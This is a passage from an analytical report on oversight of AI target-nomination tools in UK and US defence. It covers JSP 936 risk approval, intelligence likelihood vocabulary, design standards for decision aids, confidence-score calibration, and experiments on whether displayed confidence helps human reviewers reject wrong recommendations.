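Most of the rules on records concern how teams build and approve a system. Teams must record where data came from and keep it under version control, and senior leaders must keep evidence of their decisions on risk. This is much like the American concept of traceability. No clause requires a log of what a reviewer saw, how long they looked or how often they said no, so a unit could comply fully and still have no data on correct rejections.

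### Who signs off the risk

Every use of AI must have an ethical risk rating, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The organisation responsible, such as the Army, can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a body that oversees all of defence, such as the committee that approves investments. Severe and critical risks need approval from the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases from ministers.

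An advantage of the British system over the American directive, which reserves its senior review for certain autonomous weapons, is that a decision-support tool can go to the highest level of review if it is dangerous enough. The ministry also gives special attention to AI used for "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, but does not say whether this includes software that only nominates targets.

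The rating can understate the risk because the ministry tells teams to base the level of approval on *residual* risk, which is what remains if the safeguards "are in place and working as intended". In target nomination, the main safeguard is the reviewer. If a team expects reviewers to catch 90 of every 100 wrong nominations, it will rate the risk of ten wrong approvals. If the reviewers perform like Reviewer A, there will be 70. The optimistic assumption could send the decision to a less senior official, who would have less reason to ask whether anyone had tested that assumption.

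The ministry does not specifically require a trial with planted errors before a team counts human review as reducing a project's risk. Such a trial would test whether the reviewer catches mistakes, just as engineers normally test a brake before relying on it. Assessing residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, is normal in safety management, and rating every project as if it had no safeguards would create too much paperwork for ministers.

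### The unpublished toolkit and the Knowledge Tree

Part 2 of JSP 936, the "Defence AI Ethical Risk Assessment Toolkit", is not publicly available, according to the *JSP 936* page of the AI Knowledge Tree, a set of online training cards. The cards, produced with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research arm, are meant to prompt discussion in project teams. They are not policy, but they contain a fair amount of information about the toolkit.

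Teams start with a library of earlier cases and a five-question primer. *How can the MOD AI Principles help me assess and manage ethical risk?* reproduces the primer, whose questions cover what the team is trying to achieve, why it wants AI, whom the system might affect, where people will use it, and how it might fail. Teams also have a tool for identifying stakeholders and a one-page question sheet for each ethical principle.

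Some of the primer's questions are well chosen. It asks which human decisions the system will replace, support or inform, what time pressure its users will face, and what human and technical failures might lead to. A team that answered honestly would have to consider a tired analyst approving a seed drill, but the published questions don't require it to find out how often that happens.

Another card, *How much understanding is sufficient?*, describes what "appropriate" understanding means for different roles. Operators need "simple, actionable insights" and practical knowledge of how a system behaves, how it fails and where its limits are. Supervisors need a broader view of performance and risk. Decision-makers above them need to know about strategic risks, governance and ethics. Developers need full technical documentation, including the model's architecture and the history of its data.

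The division makes sense for someone driving a vehicle or launching a drone, who has little use for a model's architecture, but it suits a reviewer less well. The card assigns details such as the source of the training images to developers, yet knowing that source would make an analyst doubt a reported rocket launcher in a dealer's yard. The developer might pass it on as an "operational limit", if they recognised it as one. *What does Understanding mean in the context of AI development for UK Defence?* suggests summarised risk assessments for operators who would find full transparency overwhelming. A summary of the detector's overall risk would leave them about as well informed as the black-box passage in JSP 936 does.

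The clearest British advice on showing uncertainty is in a fictional case study, *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*. In it, a commander under time pressure follows an AI system's recommendation to order a strike, but the recommendation is based on flawed data about where civilians are. The case study advises that such a system should highlight uncertainties, give a clear rationale, offer alternative courses of action and quantify risks. If the system had stressed the weakness of its civilian data, the commander "might have reconsidered or sought additional intelligence".

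The information in this case is specific, concerns one recommendation, and reaches the commander before the decision. The word "might" is fair because the case is invented and isn't evidence of what commanders do. But this advice appears on a conversation-starter card, while the binding document has a general "should".

### How the rules work in practice

To carry out JSP 936, each of the UK Ministry of Defence's main organisations appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who submits a yearly statement on the organisation's use of AI. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first statements. It lists 17 organisations, from the Army and Royal Navy to the Hydrographic Office, and a minority reported not yet using AI.

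The ministry says its efforts are at a "formative stage". The biggest problem in all the statements was a shortage of qualified and experienced people. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but turning high-level policy into usable guidance for particular systems "remains an ongoing task". The reviewer depends on this work, because phrases like "appropriate explanations" only have meaning when someone applies them to a particular screen.

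The report also contains more favourable judgements, including that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. The judgements come from statements the organisations wrote about themselves, so the favourable ones deserve less weight and the admissions of weakness are more believable. The ministry measured organisational maturity and published no figures on how many systems had met JSP 936, how many it had halted or how well reviewers performed. The senior officers don't test or certify systems themselves.

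The UK Ministry of Defence takes advice from outside experts through its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which has no decision-making powers, according to the ministry's web page *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel*. The May meeting discussed how to apply JSP 936, according to the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024). Participants warned against letting ethical risk assessments become a "tick-box exercise" and thought that commanders would need a deeper understanding of AI than a basic training package provides.

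They also discussed urgent purchases, for which the ministry may not have time for rigorous testing. One participant suggested that this "might have to be made up for by increasing the explainability" of the system. This reverses the approach in JSP 936, where the ministry relies on testing because some systems can't be explained. Each fallback is reasonable if the other is available, but a system that can't be explained and is bought urgently would have neither. Testers also have to establish whether an explanation helps users catch mistakes, so skipping the tests removes the evidence that explanations can make up for them. Another participant called it questionable to trade away robustness and reliability for speed.

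In *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the requirements of JSP 936 one by one and found eight areas of difficulty in applying them, according to *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur. The areas include the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, human-AI interaction and ethics. Cockburn and Farrow regard the directive as a sound foundation that still needs methods, guidance and organisational skills to make it work. Their study interprets a text, so it identifies where a conscientious team is likely to have difficulty but doesn't measure how often teams do. Its findings agree with the senior officers' report, which used quite different evidence.

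Suppliers face a similar lack of detail. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* cites the rule that teams must monitor an AI system's performance "at an appropriate rate", which the ministry has yet to turn into concrete contract terms. A detector's performance could decline for months before anyone agreed that it should have been checked more often.

In 2026 the ministry's Defence AI Centre published some of the missing guidance in an *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. Whittaker describes the handbook in *AI and Defence*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon. It has a step-by-step guide to assurance and templates for model cards and for system cards, which document the risks and environment of the wider system. The section on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote. A reviewer who was given a good system card could learn about the farmland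 problem from it.

The UK Ministry of Defence's leaders now want to move faster on AI. Their open letter of 10 June, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), announced a taskforce to bring AI into intelligence analysis, planning and drone swarms. It also promised to "develop" the ministry's legal and ethical framework for AI, but did not specify whether this means stricter rules, looser rules or only additional ones. The letter does not mention JSP 936.

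It calls for a cultural shift "away from scepticism and occasional use of AI". The leaders presumably meant reluctance to try the tools, and they also ask for "responsible" use. But a reviewer's job is largely to be sceptical about particular outputs, and a junior analyst who keeps rejecting the detector's nominations may find it hard to show that they doubt those nominations rather than being reluctant to use the tool.

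## Uncertainty reporting in intelligence and design standards

British intelligence analysts use standard probability terms, which JSP 936 does not link to its clause on uncertainty. The terms belong to an older body of rules, some written by intelligence agencies after serious mistakes and others by engineers for control rooms. Some of these rules specify what a reader or operator should be told more exactly than the AI policies do, although neither group had machine-nominated targets in mind.

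### Fixed words for likelihood

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for analysts in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive grew out of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. According to the agencies' own National Intelligence University, that estimate was one of several that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress ordered evaluations of whether analysts properly express uncertainty, and an earlier version of the directive followed in 2007.

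Analysts who express a likelihood must use set terms, each with a percentage range. The British equivalent is a "yardstick" in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for the government's analysts.

| American terms | American range | British term | British range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
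| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
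| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The scales differ most in the middle. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst and a "realistic possibility" to a British one. The British scale also has gaps, so it has no term for a 92% chance.

Both countries distinguish likelihood, which concerns the event, from confidence, which concerns the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a roughly even chance of landing heads. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, their methods and how fast the situation is changing. They also state where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce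 it.

The agencies defined these words because people otherwise disagree about what they mean. In 1951 the CIA's Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia, a phrase they had all approved. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Definitions do not fully solve the problem. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the vocabulary of the UN's climate panel, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90%. Readers tended to interpret the phrase as well below 90%, even when they had the definitions, and came closer when the sentence itself included the numbers.

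PHIA chose ranges for its probability terms that match the average reader's understanding as closely as possible, but individual readers' interpretations can still vary widely. British assessments print the yardstick, which shows readers the intended ranges. ODNI requires analysts to use its probability terms but not to print the percentages beside them.

The Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to *ICs Struggle to Express*, an article on the CIA's website. PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. This argument is weaker for a detector, whose score is already a number, but a score such as 0.87 is also more precise than is justified if nobody has checked its calibration.

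### A score of 0.87 in an analyst's report

If a detector labels a seed drill in a dealer's yard as a rocket launcher with a score of 0.87, the quickest way to report this is to look up the score in the table of probability terms. The table gives "very likely" in American usage and "highly likely" in British usage.

That would be a mistake if the score were poorly calibrated. If testers had found that detections with scores around 0.87 were right only 70% of the time, the correct word in both countries would be "likely". Neither standard mentions machine scores, so an analyst has no specific duty to ask about calibration.

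Even a well-calibrated score is only a starting point, because the detector judged the object's appearance and not the place where it was standing. A probability of 0.87 is the same as odds of 87 to 13 in favour of a launcher. Suppose the analyst reckons that farm machinery of this shape is ten times as likely as a real launcher to turn up in a dealer's yard. The odds then become:

(0.87 ÷ 0.13) × (1 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.67

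Odds of 0.67 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 40%. An American analyst would now have to write that the object is "unlikely" to be a launcher, and a British analyst would write that there is a "realistic possibility" that it is one. A commander could easily react differently to the two reports, although both express the same probability. The factor of ten is invented, and a real analyst would have to defend the factor they used.

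Several parts of the American directive would lead the analyst to take this second look. ODNI wants analysts to consider contrary information, assess plausible alternatives (here including farm machinery), and describe the quality of their sources, data and methods, including the age of the information. A detector is surely a source or a method, so a good report would mention that this one was trained on images from deserts. The analyst would then say in a separate sentence that they have low confidence in the judgement because it rests on one three-day-old image.

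None of the AI policies would require the analyst to write down this much, but the directive has gaps. One is that software companies use "confidence score" for what intelligence analysts call a likelihood. An analyst who sees a "high-confidence detection" on the screen could write "we have high confidence that this is a rocket launcher". That sentence complies with the rule against mixing confidence and likelihood because it contains no likelihood term, but it presents a statement about the object as a statement about the evidence.

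It is also unclear whether the directive applies this early in the process. ODNI's rules on uncertainty cover "major analytic judgments" in "analytic products", and analysts may adapt the standards to a product's purpose and timeline. A target folder that staff compile over several days looks like an analytic product, but a yellow box that an analyst accepts with one click may not be one. By the time someone writes the folder, the analyst's approval may have replaced the score.

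The British standard is less strict. PHIA says analysts "should" use the yardstick and should explain any other probability wording. A report could therefore include the raw 0.87 if it explained what the number meant, though the analyst would need a calibration test to explain it properly.

American agencies must review their products against the directive and train their analysts every year. Reviewers can check whether a report used the right words and described its sources. ODNI notes that clear wording makes it possible to assess accuracy later, but it does not require anyone to compare the stated likelihoods with what happened. An analyst could follow every rule on wording and still describe each of 100 vehicles as "very likely" a launcher when 40 of them were tractors.

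### NATO's grades for sources and information

NATO intelligence staff also grade the material that goes into a judgement. They give the source a letter and the information a number, so a report might be graded B3.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
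| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Rating the source and the item separately lets a reviewer see when a good source has delivered a bad item. A detector that is right 90% of the time might get a B, while its label on the seed drill gets a 4 because of the dealer's yard. Anyone who later saw "B4" on the nomination would know that someone had doubted this particular label, which they couldn't learn from the detector's 90% test result.

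The scheme was designed for agents and intercepted messages, though, and fits software awkwardly. Its grades are not tied to percentages, so a score of 0.87 does not correspond to any of them. A single letter for the whole detector would hide the difference between its performance in the desert and on farmland. Staff would also have to decide what counts as confirmation. A second detector trained on the same desert images would probably make the same mistake, so its agreement should not raise a grade from 4 to 1.

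### Design standards for decision aids

Intelligence standards govern what people write, while rules on what a screen must show come from human engineering, the discipline of fitting equipment to the people who use it.

The most specific clause comes from a civilian agency, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under paragraph 5.1.14.16 of the FAA's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016), a decision aid should "estimate and indicate the certainty of analysis" and give its reasons for the estimate. *Automation*, a chapter of the 2003 edition, has the same sentence and credits it to a 1996 guide from the US nuclear regulator. Engineers working on reactor control rooms therefore had guidance on showing certainty about 24 years before the Department of Defense adopted its five AI principles.

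This clause answers the four questions better than most clauses do. The recipient is the user, because the FAA defines decision aids as systems that support human decision-making. The content is an estimate of certainty and the reason for it. In the running example, the screen might show 0.87 with a note that the object's outline matches a launcher but that few training images came from farmland. The clause doesn't specify when the information must appear, though the estimate would probably accompany the analysis. It also sets no measured result, so on a literal reading a detector would comply even if it displayed 0.99 and a sentence of boilerplate beside every object.

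A military buyer could fix the last problem by adding a calibration test, for example that detections with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 must be right 80% to 90% of the time. If 85% of 50 such detections are right, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. With 400 detections, the margin shrinks to about 3.5 points. Testers would therefore need a few hundred detections for each band of scores, and more if they wanted separate results for desert and farmland. They would also need experiments with reviewers to find out whether people catch more errors when they see a well-calibrated score.

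Other clauses in the FAA standard would also help the analyst:

- The system should indicate when data are incomplete, missing or unreliable.
- A decision aid should alert the user when a problem is beyond its capability, much as the Defense Innovation Board later hoped AI systems would.
- If the aid uses processed data, the user should be able to check the data underneath.
- Automated and other cues should be "equally prominent", so that people can look for evidence for and against before they act.

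The last of these addresses automation bias directly. Under it, the image's date and the record of a farm-machinery dealer at that address would have to stand out on the analyst's screen as much as the yellow box. The FAA, citing research by psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, says only that this "may" suppress the bias.

All these clauses use "should", and the standard covers systems that the FAA itself buys or develops. It would bind a supplier of targeting software only if a military customer wrote it into the contract. A cautious customer would also want to update it, because the 2016 edition gives "recognizing complex patterns" as an example of what people do better than machines, which is no longer a safe assumption about image recognition.

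*Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021), commissioned by the FAA, offers a possible replacement for the standard's chapter on automation. It keeps the rule on certainty and explains that users need to know when a tool is more and less reliable. However, it moves the requirement for a rationale to a separate clause and applies it to the aid's recommendation rather than its level of certainty. If an aid is 87% sure that a seed drill is a launcher, the 2016 wording would have it explain why it is 87% sure, while the proposed wording would have it explain why it thinks the object is a launcher. The second explanation can describe the seed drill's launcher-like outline without mentioning the shortage of farmland in the aid's training images. Another proposed clause partly makes up for this by having users learn what information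 the aid uses and what it lacks.

Cardosi and colleagues also propose a numerical threshold, which is rare in this field. They say a decision aid should offer a recommendation as long as it is "at least 70% reliable", based on research showing that alerts with an accuracy of about 70–75% are more useful than none, especially when people are busy. Whether the detector with different error rates in two kinds of terrain meets this threshold depends on whether reliability is measured overall or by terrain. Over all 1,000 nominations, the detector is right 90% of the time and meets the threshold. On farmland, it is right for 132 of 200 nominations, or 66%, and falls short. In any case, a threshold for useful alerts in air traffic control shouldn't be applied to air strikes, where 70% reliability would mean 300 wrong nominations in every 1,000.

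The Pentagon's main standard on human engineering is MIL-STD-1472. Intertek Inform's *Human Engineering* (2020) lists revision H, of September 2020, as current. Astro UXDS's *MIL-STD-1472 Compliance* (2022) reproduces many of the standard's rules on information systems as part of an audit of Astro, a kit of screen components for space software. The rules on menus, cursors and data entry are very detailed. For example, the system must estimate how much work remains during a long database search. None of these rules requires an estimate of whether an answer is right.

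In the audit, the makers of Astro marked their product non-compliant with an exact rule that toolbar icons must have labels. They marked it compliant with a general clause that an interface should minimise conditions that contribute to human error, but cited no measurement of errors. Anyone can see a missing label, but without a test, a supplier can believe that almost any interface reduces error.

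A companion standard, *MIL-STD-46855A*, covers how contractors carry out human engineering. Under one compulsory clause, designs "shall provide adequate decision support" to minimise decisions made under uncertainty, time stress or heavy workload. The aim is sensible, but the clause does not cover how to display uncertainty. A designer could make an analyst feel less uncertain by removing the confidence score of 0.87 and leaving only a yellow box, but the decision would be just as uncertain and the analyst would know less about that uncertainty.

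When a contract cites the military standards, their "shall" is stronger than the FAA's "should", but only for the topics the standards cover. Britain has its own defence standard on human factors integration, but the Ministry of Defence acknowledges in JSP 936 that its human factors design standard does not specifically address AI.

### "Reasonable certainty" about a target

NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine requires positive identification before an attack, which means reasonable certainty that the target is a valid military objective. American rules of engagement have used similar wording, including on the cards that soldiers carried in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither NATO's doctrine nor the public American targeting doctrine of 2018 attaches a percentage to "reasonable certainty" or explains how a machine's confidence score should count towards it.

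Using the vocabulary of Directive 203, one officer might take "reasonable certainty" to begin at "very likely", or 80%, and another at "almost certain", or 95%. If each approved 1,000 targets that only just met their own standard, the first officer would expect 200 to be wrong and the second 50.

There are good arguments against fixing a number. The time available varies as much here as it does under Directive 3000.09, and most of the evidence about a target doesn't come as a probability. A cut-off for machine scores could even make matters worse. If a detection needed a score of 0.9, reviewers might stop looking when they saw 0.91, and a supplier could meet the rule by adjusting its software to give higher scores.

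These objections apply to a universal threshold, but doctrine could still include a rule on how to use scores. The rule could be that a score alone never amounts to positive identification, or that reviewers may rely on a score only if testers have checked its calibration in similar terrain. Either rule would leave the commander's judgement intact.

### The reported revision of American doctrine

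The 2018 publication may no longer be the current American doctrine. Bloomberg reported on 25 June 2026 that the Pentagon had revised it, and most of what is publicly known about the revision comes from accounts of that report. According to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, officials approved the new version in April without disclosing it and had not released it.

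The blog describes a large change, in which a commander no longer approves each strike in advance but supervises AI recommendations and can veto them, sometimes within seconds. Newsquawk's *US Pentagon sees a broader role of AI for setting military targets* (2026), a headline from the same day, is more cautious and places that broader role "in the future". The two could describe the same passage, since doctrine often covers expected developments as well as requirements. A company blog is weak evidence for the exact meaning of a text that outsiders can't read. Neither account mentions a rule on confidence scores or a new definition of positive identification.

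If the blog is right, the change would matter more to reviewers than any wording about certainty. A reviewer who is unsure about the seed drill can stop a strike that needs approval by doing nothing, but if the reviewer has only a veto, the strike goes ahead unless someone notices the mistake and acts in time. On the ten-level automation scale in the FAA's standard, allowing a limited time to veto an action is two levels above only suggesting one. The FAA recommends going no higher than suggesting an action for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk.

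## Whether showing confidence helps people reject wrong recommendations

The FAA's design standard and the British JSP 936 both recommend telling users how certain a system is. This assumes that people review recommendations better when they see a confidence figure. Experiments support that assumption only in some conditions, and the results depend largely on how the software calculates the figure.

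### Where a score comes from

An image detector is usually a neural network, and near the end of its calculation it produces a raw number for each kind of object it can label. Suppose that for one vehicle the raw numbers are 3.2 for "rocket launcher", 1 for "tractor" and 0 for "truck". A common formula called *softmax* turns them into positive figures that add up to 1. For the launcher:

e^3.2 ÷ (e^3.2 + e^1 + e^0) ≈ 24.5 ÷ 28.3 ≈ 0.87

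The score looks like a probability, but the formula doesn't compare it with how often the detector is right. Training pushes the score of the correct label towards 1 on the training images, and can keep doing so after the network has learned to label those images correctly. The scores on new images are then too high. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of when people hand questions over to an AI, cites 2017 research that found modern neural networks poorly calibrated, with high-confidence outputs that are often wrong.

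Softmax also divides the entire score among the labels the network has. If the designers included no label for seed drills or for "something else", softmax splits a seed drill's score among launchers, tractors and trucks.

Testers can correct scores that are too high on average. In *temperature scaling*, they divide the raw numbers by a constant before applying softmax, choosing the constant that makes the scores match how often the detector is right on labeled images. If detections scored around 0.87 are right only 70% of the time, a constant of 1.7 would bring this vehicle's score down to 0.70. Scaling doesn't change which label scores highest, in this case "rocket launcher", so the detector makes as many mistakes as before.

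Even well-calibrated scores may not help a reviewer. For the detector that is wrong on 4% of desert nominations and 34% of farmland ones, a screen that showed 0.90 beside every nomination would be as well calibrated as one that showed 0.96 in the desert and 0.66 on farmland. But the second screen's scores have better *discrimination*, meaning they better separate right outputs from wrong ones. A buyer who asks only for calibration could get the first screen.

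### The same detector in two places

Carefully calibrated confidence scores can become inaccurate when the detector moves to a new location. Suppose it flags 95% of military objects and 5% of civilian ones, and scans 2,000 objects in each of two places.

| | Half the objects are military | One in twenty is military |
|---|---|---|
| Military objects | 1,000 | 100 |
| Military objects flagged | 950 | 95 |
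| Civilian objects | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Civilian objects flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 95% | 50% |

The same detector tells the two kinds of object apart equally well in both places. But if testers calculated its confidence from the first mix of objects, the screen will still show 95% beside every flag in the second place, where half the flags are wrong.

A flag multiplies the odds that an object is military by 95 ÷ 5, or 19. If half the objects are military, a flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 19:1, which is a 95% probability. If one in twenty is military, it raises them from 1:19 to only 1:1, which is 50%.

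Testers have reason to include many military objects in a test, because they need enough of them to measure performance. But most vehicles in most places are civilian. So when the confidence displayed for a military identification is wrong, it will usually be too high, which is dangerous because it can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong recommendation.

Anyone who knew the true proportion of military objects could correct the score. If it were one in ten, the odds that a flagged object was military would be 19 ÷ 9, or about 2.1 to 1, and the screen should show 68%. In a war, nobody knows the proportion exactly, and it changes as forces move. The screen could at least state the proportion used to calculate the score. An analyst looking at a farming district would then know to discount a score based on half the vehicles being launchers.

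### Early results with pilots and soldiers

Some of the early research concerned combat identification aids. A device on a soldier's rifle sends out a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If there is no answer, the target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend with a broken transponder. Researchers told users how reliable the aid was and tried to measure their reliance on it through their response bias (where they drew the line between friend and enemy). A single reliability figure can help soldiers put that line in a sensible place, but the figure is the same every time a signal goes unanswered.

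Seeing an aid's confidence update continually can help people more than knowing only its overall reliability. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw its confidence update continually, and they had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and more often reversed their first response when that response wasn't working.

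Reversing a response that isn't working is close to a correct rejection, but these pilots could tell from the aircraft's behaviour that something was wrong while they could still act. An analyst who approves a seed drill as a target gets no such warning before the missile lands.

*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) reports a more recent experiment on decisions about lethal force, which recruited 36 active-duty soldiers and analysed the results of 29. In virtual reality, a figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier, who had to call it friendly or enemy while watching nearby windows for a civilian. In one block of trials, the figure had only a plain box around it. In the other two, the box showed a simulated threat estimate, from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy", as either a bar or a row of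 ten dots.

Neither display clearly changed the overall error rate. But for figures in an unmistakable uniform who started far away, 18% of the soldiers' "enemy" calls were wrong with the plain box, compared with 33% with the dots and 39% with the bar.

Gardony and colleagues did not test those differences directly, and the estimates are imprecise. The range for the plain box alone runs from 6% to 34%. They think soldiers learn to be slow to call anyone an enemy, for fear of hitting their own side, and gave up some of this caution when a distant figure was hard to see and a display showed an answer. The soldiers may also have relied on the simulated estimate most when it was least accurate, which was when the figure had just appeared. They took 3.3 seconds on average, much less time than most reviewers at a headquarters would have, so the result applies better to a soldier behind a gunsight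 than to an analyst at a desk.

### Well-calibrated scores and the person's own knowledge

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy checked the calibration of the confidence scores they used in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), so poor calibration can't explain their disappointing result. They asked 72 online workers to guess, from eight facts such as age and occupation, whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. Each worker guessed first, then saw information from an AI, and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. In some conditions, workers were told how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. The AI was right in 75% of cases, and the workers on their own were right in 65%.

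Showing the scores affected whether workers trusted the AI but did not improve accuracy. When the AI's confidence was above 80%, workers who saw the score chose the AI's answer significantly more often than workers who didn't. Between 50% and 80% there was little difference, though workers who saw the score may have doubted the AI more when it was below 60%.

So the display did more to make people accept strong recommendations than to make them reject weak ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the workers could not improve on the AI's answers when it was unsure, because the cases that were hard for the AI were hard for them too. For example, if the AI is right on 55% of the hard cases and the worker on 52%, independently of each other, the worker is right only 47% of the time when they disagree. A worker who keeps their own answer because the score is low will then do slightly worse than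 one who accepts the AI's.

A target reviewer has two advantages over the census workers. The workers had to choose one of two answers, whereas a reviewer who is also unsure when the machine's confidence is low can hold the nomination back and ask for another image. An analyst may also have information that the detector lacks, such as the address of the machinery dealer. Zhang and colleagues tried to test the effect of such information by giving some workers the person's marital status and telling them that the AI didn't have it. This made no significant difference to how far they trusted the AI. But the AI was nearly as accurate without marital status (83% against 84% in separate tests), so the workers' advantage was tiny. The experiment also had only nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

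Other experiments give more support to showing confidence. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a comparison of interface designs for high-stakes decisions, reports that showing confidence made people follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a test of a breast-cancer aid, found that displaying low confidence made clinicians agree with the aid less and take longer over the diagnosis. This is weaker evidence, because the clinicians may have rejected correct advice as well as wrong advice.

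### When the scores are too high

Even modestly overstated confidence can lead people to accept more wrong advice. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time for every group. Its displayed confidence averaged 70% for one group, 80% for another and 60% for a third. People who saw the calibrated scores adopted wrong advice 28% of the time, compared with 41% for those who saw scores ten points too high. Scores that were too low led people to reject more correct advice. Both kinds of error reduced how much the AI improved people's accuracy.

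Only 26% of the people who used the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and most of the others thought its confidence was about right.

Li and colleagues tested a warning on another 126 people. They told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, gave feedback after each practice task and reported the AI's overall performance at the end of the practice. This time 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised the problem, and they followed wrong advice less often. But they also came to distrust the AI's answers in general and rejected more correct ones, so their results were no better overall. They became something like Reviewer C, who catches more errors only by rejecting more of everything. That trade-off might still be worthwhile where a wrong approval can kill civilians.

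People can do better than this if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI had correctly picked the colour with the most dots. There were always equal numbers of dots in each colour, so participants could use only the AI's confidence score and the feedback after each judgement.

When the AI was overconfident, participants at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. With normal scores, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 48% to 18%, while acceptance of right answers rose from 72% to 90%. This raised d′, which measures how well a reviewer tells wrong answers from right ones, from about 0.6 to 2.2. Participants had therefore learned to read the score, and had not just become more cautious. But when a higher score meant that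 the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of participants never learned to read it.

Few real detectors will produce scores as informative as the ones in this experiment, which would have let someone who used them perfectly judge 97% of the answers correctly. Participants also learned whether they were right within moments of each judgement, while people reviewing targets may wait weeks for a damage assessment, if they get one at all.

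### Numbers, labels and single cases

Some screens show a label such as "high confidence" instead of a number. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested such labels in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* by giving 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label suited the advice (high on right answers, low on wrong ones) and by two points when it didn't.

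Fregosi and colleagues call the two groups of puzzles "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", which could mislead someone buying a detector. Calibration usually describes many outputs taken together, so even a well-calibrated detector gives some wrong answers with high confidence, and this study would count those as miscalibrated. People in the experiment followed the confidence label, which helped them when it suited the advice (high for right, low for wrong) and hurt them otherwise. When people started with the right answer and then received wrong advice, the ratio of switching to keeping their answer was 0.46 if the advice carried a high-confidence label and 0.14 if it carried a low one.

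The choice between labels and numbers is less settled. Labels are easy to read, but researchers disagree about what they mean. Fregosi and colleagues note that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium. Labels also discard information. If "high" covers everything above 0.9, a nomination with a one-in-ten chance of being wrong gets the same label as one with a one-in-a-hundred chance. The soldiers' bar and dots both displayed a number, and neither clearly worked better.

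### Uncertainty in words

Target-nomination software may increasingly include language models, which can express doubt in a sentence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied whether such sentences help. Its task resembles target review in one respect: the machine has to find the object that fits a description, and a person has to judge whether it found the right one.

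In the puzzle task, a person who can see the finished pattern gives an instruction such as "place the pink spiral piece at the top left", and an AI chooses from 24 similar pieces. The researchers showed 210 online participants in Britain recorded exchanges from the instructor's side. Participants could accept the AI's move or step in, for example by undoing it or asking the AI to check. The AI had chosen the right piece in 36% of the moves they saw.

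Each participant saw one of five versions. The percentages are group averages, and d′ follows from them.

| What participants saw | Stepped in on wrong moves | Stepped in on right moves | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's usual message | 22% | 21% | 0.0 |
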